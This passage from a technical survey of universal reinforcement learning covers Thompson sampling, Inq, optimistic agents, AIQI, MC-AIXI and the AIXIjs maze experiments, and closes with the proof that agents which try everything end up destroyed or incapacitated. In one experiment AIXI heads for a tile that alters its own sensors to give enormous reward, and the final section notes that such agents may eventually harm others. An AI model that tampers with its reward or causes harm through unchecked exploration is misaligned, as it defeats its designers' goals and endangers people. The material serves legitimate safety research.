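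*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this one doesn't limit how fast the horizon grows. It also holds for priors with infinite entropy, because the proof doesn't use the prior's entropy.

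Leike explains the result informally. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true environment can give, it acts on that prediction, gets less than predicted, and lowers its belief in that environment. An environment that predicts too little reward is harder to refute, because its predictions may come true when the agent acts on them. But the true environment keeps a positive share of the posterior, so the agent also keeps drawing it, or others with equally good policies. The agent then gets more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted, and they lose weight. This reasoning is fairly easy to make exact for deterministic environments. When chance is involved, a low reward may just be bad luck, and the actual proof uses a different statistical method.

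The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it follows the policy of each environment it draws for a full horizon. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a two-step path with no reward on the way might open at some future time and lead to a reward of 1. The path never opens, but some hypotheses in which it has just opened always remain, so the agent draws one of them infinitely often. After one step down the path, turning back would have a value of 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent instead follows the drawn environment's policy and takes the second step, which has a value of at most 0.405. This gap of at least 0.045 keeps recurring. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that drew again at every step could be strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about discounting.

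They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* cites their paper as proof that it is, but their paper proves optimality in mean, which does not generally imply weak optimality.

BayesExp explores whatever is informative, so it eventually learns what untried actions would do, whereas Thompson sampling tries only policies that are best under some hypothesis and may never learn about the rest. Both agents need the designer to choose a decreasing sequence $\varepsilon_t$. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes this as a disadvantage that comes with their guarantees, since AIXI has no such setting.

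### When Thompson sampling has low regret

Regret measures the early losses that an asymptotic guarantee ignores. It is the difference over the first $m$ steps, without discounting, between the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment and that of the agent:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \sup_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right]$$

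If an agent opens the door to hell, its regret is $m$, the largest possible. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per step, $R_m/m$, shrinks to zero as $m$ grows.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The effect of early mistakes fades because the environment is recoverable, and new mistakes lose less and less reward on average because Thompson sampling is optimal in mean.

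Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the discount function but makes recoverability hard, as in the earlier maze. The researchers suggest the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ instead. With a tolerance of 1%, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000. The horizon grows without limit, but it shrinks as a fraction of the agent's age, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in any finite world where some policy leads from each state to every other.

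If the world is not recoverable, even an agent that knows the true environment and follows its best discounted policy can have linear regret. Discounting may lead it to take a quick reward that permanently lowers its later rewards.

The theorem gives no rate, and the early losses can be large. In a bandit with 101 arms, suppose the first arm always gives a reward of 0.95, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal belief in each possibility, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm forever and loses 0.05 per step. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong arms before it finds the best one. Even if it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it has lost about 50 after 100 steps, compared with 5 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Its total loss is the smaller of the two only after about 1,000 steps.

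Thompson sampling can also behave almost exactly like AIXI. The universal class includes the mixture $\xi$, and a designer can give it a prior weight such as 0.999. This weight never changes, so the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy in 999 of every 1,000 draws. Leike and colleagues' theorem still applies, so the remaining draws provide enough tests to make the agent optimal in mean.

### Why random exploration misses rare events

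A simpler agent could take random actions at a rate that falls towards zero, but it may miss the rare events that Cohen and colleagues warn about. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent takes a random action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. Over its infinite life, it explores an average of $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$ time while the door is open. The chance that it never explores while the door is open is about 29%.

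The following table gives the expected number of explorations at steps when the door is open, for two patterns of opening and three rates.

| Chance of exploring at step $t$ | Door open at 2, 4, 8, 16, … | Door open at 4, 16, 256, 65,536, … |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 1 | 0.32 |
| $1/\log_2 t$ | no limit | 1 |
| Always 1% | no limit | no limit |

For any exploration rate that falls to zero, we can make the opportunities for useful exploration so rare that the expected number the agent explores is finite, and it may then miss them all. An agent that explores at a constant rate will find these opportunities in the long run, but it never stops giving up reward to explore.

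Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which starts random bursts with probability $1/n$ at step $n$, is nevertheless weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. With a fixed horizon, the door affects the best possible value only during the few steps before it opens, so missing it hardly changes the agent's average performance but rules out strong optimality.

Exploration based on information doesn't have this weakness. If an agent would gain 0.08 bits by going through the door now, it would gain as much at the next opening, however long it has to wait. An agent that goes through with a probability of 8% each time the door opens has a 98% chance of going through at least once in 50 openings.

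### Inq

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, explores in this way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It considers "expeditions", which are exploratory plans of every length. At each step it does the following:

1. For each length $m$, find the $m$-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. Do the same for expeditions that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago and would still be under way.
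2. Take the next action of each such expedition with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

3. With the remaining probability, take the action with the highest expected reward.

The gain in this formula is the gain expected at the start of the expedition, and the designer chooses the constant $\eta$. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the dogmatic prior and $\eta = 1$, the best one-step expedition gives Inq a 3.2% chance of pressing right immediately, and the best two-step expedition adds 8.3%.

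Inq chooses again at every step instead of committing to a whole expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition three times in a row, with a probability of at most 1/36 each time, or at most 1 in 46,656 overall. Choosing step by step avoids the repeated drops in value that prevent Thompson sampling from having the strong guarantee, though it looks inefficient.

The proof of strong optimality uses the finite-information argument. Inq completes an $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$, and the expedition's expected information gain is at least $\rho/\eta$. Since the total information is finite, the expected sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all starting times is also finite, at most $m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)/w(\mu)$. Each $\rho$ must therefore shrink to zero. Because the first term in the formula for $\rho$ is constant, this can happen only if the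 expected information gain from expeditions of every fixed length shrinks to zero. Eventually, Inq accurately predicts the results of every plan within its horizon and almost always takes the action that earns the most reward.

This doesn't conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which covers only deterministic policies. In their example with "up" and "down", a deterministic agent has to give up pressing down three times in a row, because its value drops to about 0.36 whenever it is about to do so.

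The value of an agent that chooses at random is an average over its possible future actions. If the agent has only a tiny chance of pressing "down" three times, its value stays close to 0.5, even after one press of "down", because it will still probably press "up" next. The agent can therefore go on exploring forever while its chance of exploring shrinks to zero.

Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting. Inq's predictions for any fixed number of steps ahead eventually become accurate, but an unbounded horizon could grow faster than Inq learns. Its designers tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They also note that no computable policy can achieve this, even one that makes random choices.

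### Optimistic agents

An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience hasn't refuted. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, start with a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward, out of those that fit its history, and follows the best policy for it. If a percept contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and picks again.

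In the two-button example, the agent tries the right button first because the 5-bit program predicts a reward of 1. If it gives no reward, the agent goes back to the left button. The agent doesn't use the prior weights, so a dogmatic prior has no effect on it.

With a finite class of hypotheses, the agent can be wrong only finitely many times. After the last contradiction, the hypothesis it is using predicts every percept correctly, so the agent receives the reward that hypothesis predicted. No remaining hypothesis predicted more reward, and the true environment is among those remaining, so the agent is acting optimally even if its hypothesis is false.

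The same reasoning limits the number of mistakes. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is $\delta$, the agent's value is within $\delta$ of the best at all but at most

$$|\mathcal{M}| \cdot \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments in the class. For ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 460 steps. None of the results above for BayesExp, Thompson sampling or Inq gives such a concrete figure.

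When environments involve chance, a single percept may not rule one out, so the agent discards an environment once the probability it gives the history is less than a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment gives it. An unlikely history could eliminate the true environment, so the guarantee holds only with probability $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. With 11 environments and $z = 0.001$, this probability is 99%. Sunehag and Hutter also extend the result to infinite classes that are compact, but not to the class of all computable environments.

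An optimistic agent can do very badly when its class of hypotheses is infinite and unrestricted. In the earlier example, a safe action gives reward 1/2 and a risky action may start to give reward 1 at some step $i$. However often the risky action has failed, the class still contains a hypothesis in which it starts to give reward 1 now. The optimistic agent therefore keeps choosing the risky action, and gets no reward if that step never comes.

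In 2015, the same two researchers described agents that hold only a few explicit hypotheses at a time. One part of the agent generates new hypotheses, and another acts optimistically on those it currently holds. Each new hypothesis can mislead the agent for only a limited number of steps, so if the agent adds them slowly enough, the share of its time that it spends misled shrinks to zero. For instance, if it adds one each time the number of steps doubles, it will have added about 20 after a million steps.

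They also considered laws, which are theories that each predict only part of the next percept. An environment is then a combination of laws, and refuting one law eliminates every environment that contains it. Twenty pairs of rival laws give about a million possible environments but only 40 laws, so a limit on mistakes that depends on the number of laws is far lower than one that depends on the number of environments.

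### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

All the agents above predict percepts and use the predictions to plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which instead directly predicts the reward that will follow each action. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting the return, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. At each step, AIQI uses a mixture of these rules to estimate the expected return of every action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

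The paper proves that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. The designer can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small but not zero, because the random actions never stop. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIQI can achieve this by looking 66 steps ahead, using 1,000 levels of return and acting at random once in 1,000 steps. AIQI also learns from $N$ separate sequences, each with returns at only every $N$th step, so that every return it uses is already complete. In this example, $N$ is at least 104.

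AIQI explores at a constant rate, so it eventually finds rare events, but this can take a very long time. With two actions and the settings above, the chance of producing a particular sequence of 38 actions by random choice alone is about $10^{-125}$. The proof requires AIQI's estimates to be accurate along sequences of roughly this length, but it gives no useful limit on how long AIQI takes to reach that accuracy.

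The theorem also requires that discounting be geometric or faster, and that the mixture contain a "grain of truth", meaning that one of its rules predicts AIQI's returns correctly. The second condition is circular, because the returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. The paper cites a known solution that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

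AIQI also becomes nearly Bayes-optimal. On the histories it produces, its value under the mixture $\xi$ is eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. However, it learns less than AIXI from another policy's data. Suppose opening a chest and then emptying it gives a reward of 1, a nearby coin gives 0.3, and the policy in the data empties only a tenth of the chests it opens. AIQI learns that opening a chest gives 0.1 on average, so it takes the coin. AIXI learns what each action does and plans to open the chest and empty it. The paper proves that in some cases of this kind, AIXI eventually acts optimally but AIQI doesn't come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value.

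## What runnable versions of these agents did

AIXI and the other agents that consider every computable environment are incomputable, so nobody can run them exactly. Some incomputable agents are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce successive answers that eventually settle on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable if it is to guide practical research. They prove that AIXI, with its usual action rule and an infinite horizon, is not limit computable for at least some universal computers. A slightly modified agent is limit computable if it only has to stay within a small fixed distance of the best value.

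Ties between actions are one obstacle. Suppose a program's estimates for pressing left and pressing right both approach 0.5. The program can't determine whether the two values are exactly equal or differ by a billionth, so its preferred action may keep switching forever. An agent that accepts a small loss can switch only when another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin, such as 0.01. It then stops switching once the estimates have nearly settled.

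The other obstacle is that environments may stop producing percepts. The usual action rule takes a limit over longer and longer futures, so it counts a reward only in futures that never end. If an action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, the rule assigns that action a value of 0. To apply the rule, a program would have to determine which environments go on forever, which no program can do even in the limit. Leike and Hutter's modified agent counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not the environment continues.

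Leike and Hutter apply the same idea to BayesExp in their work on knowledge-seeking agents. They expect the original BayesExp not to be limit computable, because it follows exactly optimal policies. A version that follows nearly optimal policies is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### A smaller mixture and a sampled plan

Limit computability puts no bound on how long a good answer takes, so a runnable agent needs substitutes for AIXI's learning and planning that need less computation. For learning, designers replace the universal mixture with a mixture over a small class of models that a computer can update quickly. For planning, they replace the full calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which randomly samples possible futures.

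The full calculation is too slow even in tiny worlds. In a maze with 4 actions and 16 possible observations, looking 8 steps ahead means considering $(4 \times 16)^8$ futures, or about 280 trillion, before counting the different rewards. Tree search might simulate 500 of them, favoring actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried, and average the rewards that follow each action.

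In each simulated future, the agent updates its beliefs as if the percepts were real, then restores its earlier beliefs afterwards. Aslanides stresses this step, which lets the plan take into account what the agent would learn. With enough samples, the search finds the best plan for the agent's model and horizon. In practice, the horizon is often only a few steps.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Joel Veness and four colleagues, describes MC-AIXI, the first practical approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI turns its history into a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, rules about how many recent bits matter in each situation. A method called context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to smaller trees. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or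 less, and MC-AIXI used depths of 32 to 96. It can still update the whole average quickly, in time that doesn't grow with the agent's age.

The researchers tested MC-AIXI on nine small games without telling it the rules. It came close to the best possible score in eight of them. The table shows what it needed in five of these.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulated futures per move | Search time per move | Average reward |
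|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

Tiger directly tests whether an agent will give up reward for information. One door hides a tiger, which subtracts 100 points, and the other hides gold worth 10. Listening subtracts 1 point and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. After one listen it is −6.5, and after two listens that agree it is about +6.7. The agent therefore has to plan at least two listens before opening a door.

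In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. Listening twice, standing up and opening a door takes four steps. A simpler planner that used the same learned model but didn't build a search tree scored an average of −0.97 per step, compared with 3.97 for MC-AIXI. In most of the other games the two planners scored about the same, so an accurate model mattered more than deep planning.

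These games are weaker evidence of how AIXI would choose tests on its own, because MC-AIXI often acted at random while it was learning. The probability of a random action started at 90% or more and fell slowly. In tic-tac-toe, it was still about 61% after 500,000 steps, and nearly four-fifths of the actions up to then had been random. The researchers switched random exploration off only when they measured the scores.

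The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and whatever was in a direct line of sight, and could smell food a few cells away. MC-AIXI, which planned only four steps ahead, learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view.

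Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. The agent does badly if short suffix trees can't predict its environment, which rules out real images and sound. Full Bayesian planning also takes too much computation for anything but very short horizons, so they had to add random exploration.

### A maze with a hidden dispenser

AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser, lets users compare AIXI with several of its variants. Aslanides wrote it for a 2016 thesis, and Aslanides, Leike and Hutter published further results in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017).

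The standard world is a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can move in four directions or stay still. It sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile holds a dispenser, which gives 100 points with a probability of 75% at each step the agent spends there. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can find it only by standing on it and receiving points.

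The researchers averaged each result over 50 runs, typically of 200 steps. The agents usually simulated 600 futures per move and planned 6 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 6 steps carry only about 6% of the total weight on future reward. AIXI started with equal belief in every hypothesis instead of a universal prior.

The agents used one of two models. With the location model, an agent knows the layout of the maze and how often the dispenser gives a reward, but not where the dispenser is. There are at most 100 hypotheses, and a single reward rules out all but one. With the tile model, the agent also has to learn the layout, and it treats each tile as independent of the others, so finding one dispenser gives it no information about whether there are more.

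### Knowledge seekers and the noise trap

The next table shows how much of the reachable maze each knowledge seeker had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeker | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Entropy seeker, scored by minus the probability | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Entropy seeker, scored by the logarithm | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

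With the location model, the information seeker has nothing left to learn once it finds the dispenser, so it wanders at random and happens to visit a few more tiles. The entropy seekers stay on the dispenser because its irregular rewards are the only thing they still can't predict. The difference of 11 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so this result is fairly weak evidence by itself. The result is much clearer with the tile model, where the information seeker visited over 90% of the maze within 100 steps and walked away from the dispenser to keep exploring.

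Aslanides then put a tile that produced random percepts next to the starting position. Both entropy seekers stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored normally. Theory predicts this behaviour for an entropy seeker offered a fair die.

The planner also contributes to the difference between the two entropy seekers. Tree search requires a highest and lowest possible score, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, so the programmer has to guess one. A poor guess distorts the search, and this partly explains the result in the last row of the table.

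### AIXI in the maze

An agent that knew the dispenser's location earned far more than AIXI, as expected. The informed agent still fell short of the best possible average, because its planner wasted simulations on plans such as going left, right, left and right again. AIXI's results varied widely between runs. It sometimes found the dispenser early and sometimes didn't find it at all.

With either model, AIXI had largely stopped exploring by about step 150. With the location model, stopping is right once it has found the dispenser. A run in a 20 × 20 maze with more than one dispenser is closer to what Orseau's theorem describes. In that run, AIXI used the tile model, explored much of the maze and settled at a poor dispenser without finding a better one. However, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead might also settle too early, so we can't attribute this result to Bayes-optimal planning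 alone.

Aslanides also tested a version of the dogmatic prior. The agent began with a strong belief that the tiles next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost 1 point per step while it waited in the corner. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward. The theory predicts this behavior, and the short horizon isn't needed to explain it.

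In another maze, one tile let the agent alter its own sensors so that every later percept carried a reward of about $10^{16}$. AIXI searched for the dispenser until this tile came within its 6-step horizon, then went straight to the tile. After that, it had no reason to prefer one action over another.

The thesis reports that AIXI earns considerably less reward with the tile model, because the agent has more to learn and sometimes leaves the dispenser to look for others. The 2017 paper reports that AIXI earns significantly more with the tile model, because the extra uncertainty keeps the agent exploring. Both report that AIXI explores more with the tile model, so its exploration depends strongly on the model, but the conflicting results don't support a firm conclusion about which model earns it more reward.

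Another unexplained result is that both entropy seekers earned more reward than AIXI with the location model. They had an advantage in this maze because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but Aslanides still expected AIXI to do at least as well. Giving AIXI's planner 2,000 simulations per move made little difference, and Aslanides considered a programming error possible but unlikely. Bayes-optimality doesn't rule the result out. It guarantees the highest average reward over all the places where the dispenser might be, but every run used the same maze with the dispenser in the same place. The guarantee also assumes full planning, which AIXI's planner only approximates.

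### How much the planner matters

AIXI did worse when the dispenser always gave a reward than when it gave one 75% of the time, although a reliable dispenser should be easier to find. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains that when the dispenser is reliable, a single visit to an empty tile rules that tile out. The tiles that could still hold the dispenser are soon beyond the agent's short horizon, so it can't plan a route to them.

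Aslanides tested the planner with an agent that already knew everything about its environment, so its mistakes had nothing to do with exploration. The agent could choose a reward of 4 at every step or a reward of 1,000 that required six steps of patience. Its performance was sensitive to a planner setting that controls how widely the search spreads its simulations. At 0.01 the agent always took the small reward, and between 0.05 and 0.5 it behaved optimally. At 1, the default, it sometimes found the large reward but missed it too often to reach the best average.

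### Thompson sampling and the simplest hypothesis

Thompson sampling did much worse than AIXI in the standard maze, and in the thesis none of its 50 runs found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. With the location model, the agent draws one tile at random, walks to it and waits there for the rest of the horizon. After four steps without a reward, the agent is more than 99% sure that the tile is empty, so much of this waiting is wasted. If the tile is beyond the planning horizon, the agent does nothing useful. A shorter horizon would reduce the waiting but put more tiles out of reach.

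Part of the gap came from how the researchers set the budget. Thompson sampling plans with one environment at a time, while AIXI has to use the whole mixture, so AIXI takes longer to simulate each future. The gap narrowed when both agents had a horizon of 10 steps and 100 milliseconds per move. Thompson sampling did better than a standard learning algorithm that took random actions 5% of the time, whose average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

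These results don't conflict with Thompson sampling's asymptotic guarantee, which puts no limit on early losses.

The minimum description length (MDL) agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that its experience hasn't refuted. All the hypotheses in the location model are about equally complex, so Aslanides ranked them by the position of the tile, starting from the corner where the agent begins. When the dispenser gave a reward 75% of the time, the agent stayed in that corner for the whole run. If the dispenser were in the corner, the probability of ten steps without a reward would be about one in a million, but not zero, so the agent never counted the hypothesis as refuted.

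When the dispenser always gave a reward, the agent could refute each hypothesis in one step. It checked the tiles in order and earned significantly more reward than AIXI, partly because the dispenser came early in that order. AIXI, with its uniform prior, often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching near the start.

The 2017 paper also defines a version of the MDL agent that weighs simplicity against fit, which should avoid the failure in the corner. If each missed reward counts as $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of evidence against a hypothesis, five misses cancel a 10-bit advantage in simplicity.

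### Inq and BayesExp

The 2017 paper describes BayesExp but reports no runs of it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* compares runs of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in AIXIjs. Each maze had one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The researchers again used 50 runs, 600 simulated futures and a horizon of 6, and set Inq's exploration constant $\eta$ to 1.

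Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well in 10 × 10 mazes. In 20 × 20 mazes, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. The researchers think this is because Thompson sampling often draws a dispenser location beyond its planning horizon and then moves at random, while Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to go to the nearest unvisited tiles. If so, a planner that could plan farther ahead might remove much of the difference.

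The researchers conclude that Inq's way of exploring is practical and effective for agents with manageable model classes. The runs support this for mazes, but they don't show that added exploration improves on AIXI, because the comparison didn't include AIXI. The runs also can't test strong asymptotic optimality, Inq's theoretical advantage over BayesExp, because that property concerns only the long run.

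### What a small maze leaves out

Orseau's theorem depends on a world that changes after the agent has stopped testing, but these mazes never change, and the location model contains no hypothesis in which they do. The mazes also lack the rare opportunities that random exploration can miss.

Mistakes in the standard maze also do little harm. The agent loses 1 point for a wasted step and 10 for a collision, and it can always walk back. An agent that visits every tile therefore looks like a good explorer, even though the same habit could destroy it in a world with real traps. Visiting a new tile is almost the only kind of test available, so these runs provide little evidence about whether an agent could design a useful experiment in a more complicated world.

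### Later approximations

Later work has mostly tried to give AIXI better models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) applies an agent to controlling an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections. The agent has to balance the burden of its measures against the burden of the disease. Even if each person could only be infected or uninfected, the network would have more than $10^{341}$ possible states.

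The agent in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) works with a changing set of models, up to ten at a time. For epidemic control, its model summarises the situation as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, which allow about a million combinations. Like MC-AIXI, the agent explores by taking random actions at a decreasing rate and plans by tree search, so better models haven't removed the need for these shortcuts.

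*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) says practical approximation remains a key area of interest. One newer proposal, Self-AIXI, replaces the computationally demanding planning step. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it predicts its own actions with a mixture of policies and uses those predictions to choose its next action, instead of searching through every possible future. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that the agent gives more weight to policies that predict its actions well and gradually improves its estimates of each action's value. Because these estimates can build up over the agent's whole life, this approach might avoid the six-step horizon that affected many of the AIXIjs results.

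## Why trying everything ends in destruction or incapacity

An agent that explores a dangerous world as thoroughly as it would the harmless AIXIjs maze will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2020, and they call the second outcome being incapacitated.

The theorem applies more generally to any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments and whose true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. For such an agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event can be anything that a complete history settles, such as the agent pressing the red button at some point or the agent being destroyed.

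### The premises

The first premise is strong asymptotic optimality, which Inq satisfies when its horizon is bounded. The property must hold in every computable environment, including those that suddenly change after a million steps.

The second premise is the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value stays below the maximum of 1 by some margin in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

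The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, if the agent gets 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth, its value at a discount factor of 0.9 never rises above about 0.94. The assumption would fail if the designers decided to give the agent near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but doing so would effectively freeze its policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even when permanent near-maximal reward is available.

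Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1/2 per step at a depot. Once a day it passes a rope bridge. Crossing takes 20 steps and earns nothing, with a 1% chance that the bridge breaks and the robot is lost for good. No policy in this world has a value above 1/2, so the No Heaven assumption holds.

### Why the agent can never stop trying

The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' "Try Everything" Lemma. Under this lemma, if a situation that a program can recognise keeps coming up, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will respond to it infinitely many times by following any given computable plan for any given number of steps.

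The first case is a one-step plan: step onto the bridge. Suppose there is a positive probability that the robot does this exactly seven times and then never again, although it still passes the bridge every day.

1. Construct a second world that is identical to the true one until the robot steps onto the bridge for the eighth time. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 forever. This world is computable, because a program can simulate the true world, recognise the bridge and count to eight.
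2. Until the eighth time, the robot receives percepts with the same probabilities in both worlds. It therefore has the same positive probability of stopping after seven in the second world.
3. If it does stop there, it passes up a value of 1 every day. Its own value stays near 1/2, because without the eighth step it gets only what the true world gives.
4. The gap between the best value and the robot's own value therefore never shrinks to zero. But a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must close this gap with probability 1 in every computable world, including the second one. This is a contradiction.

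The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of tries, so the robot steps onto the bridge infinitely often.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. The robot takes the first step of the crossing infinitely often. If it took the second step only finitely many times, there would be a computable world in which taking it once more leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the robot would keep missing that reward too. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that the robot completes all 20.

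The third step of the proof depends on the No Heaven assumption. If the robot were already earning a reward of 1 at every time step, it could not do better in any other world, so it could stop exploring without missing out on reward.

The proof holds whatever the robot believes, because even after a million crossings without finding anything, there is still a computable world in which the next crossing is rewarded. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump.

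Lattimore and Hutter described a strongly asymptotically optimal agent as one that must eventually stop exploring, but the lemma requires it to explore forever. Inq reconciles the two by exploring with a probability that shrinks to zero slowly enough that exploration never ends. If the robot decided independently each day whether to cross, with probability $1/d$ on day $d$, it would cross infinitely often. With probability $1/d^2$, it would almost certainly stop crossing eventually, and the guarantee would fail.

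### From repeated tries to certain disaster

If every crossing has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $N$ crossings is at most $0.99^N$. This bound is about 37% after 100 crossings and 0.004% after 1,000. If the bridge stays dangerous, the lemma implies that a robot that survives forever must cross it infinitely many times, so its chance of surviving forever is zero.

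The general proof is the same with any probability $\varepsilon > 0$ in place of 1%. Some runs of a plan may overlap, so Cohen and colleagues count only runs that don't, and there are still infinitely many of these. Each one multiplies the chance that the event has not happened by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so the event is certain to happen eventually, even if the risk per try is one in a billion.

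The theorem doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction. Destruction could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it receives. The researchers deliberately leave the choice open because any simple definition has awkward cases. For instance, if an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, some people would say that the agent survived.

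The theorem covers every event, so it also applies to harm to others. If the robot keeps having a fixed chance of burning down the depot, it will eventually do so unless that event first becomes inaccessible, as it usually would if the robot were destroyed.

### What "inaccessible" means

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if there are four things:

- a computable plan that can bring the event about;
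- a situation that a program can recognise and that occurs infinitely often;
- a fixed number of steps $k$;
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$.

Whenever the situation occurs, following the plan for $k$ steps must have a probability above $\varepsilon$ of causing the event. If no combination meets this condition, the event has become inaccessible.

Suppose the bridge is the only danger in the robot's world. The robot's destruction becomes inaccessible if someone removes the bridge. It also becomes inaccessible if someone moves the bridge farther away every day, because no fixed number of steps will always be enough to reach it.

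An inaccessible event may still be possible. Suppose engineers strengthen the bridge after each crossing, so that the risk is 1/4 the first time, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Every crossing carries some risk, but the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$. If the robot keeps crossing forever, it has a 50% chance of surviving every crossing.

### The version for weak asymptotic optimality

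A weakly asymptotically optimal agent has to close the gap only on average over time, so it can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for such an agent, every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the situation in the definition occurs in a positive share of all steps in the long run.

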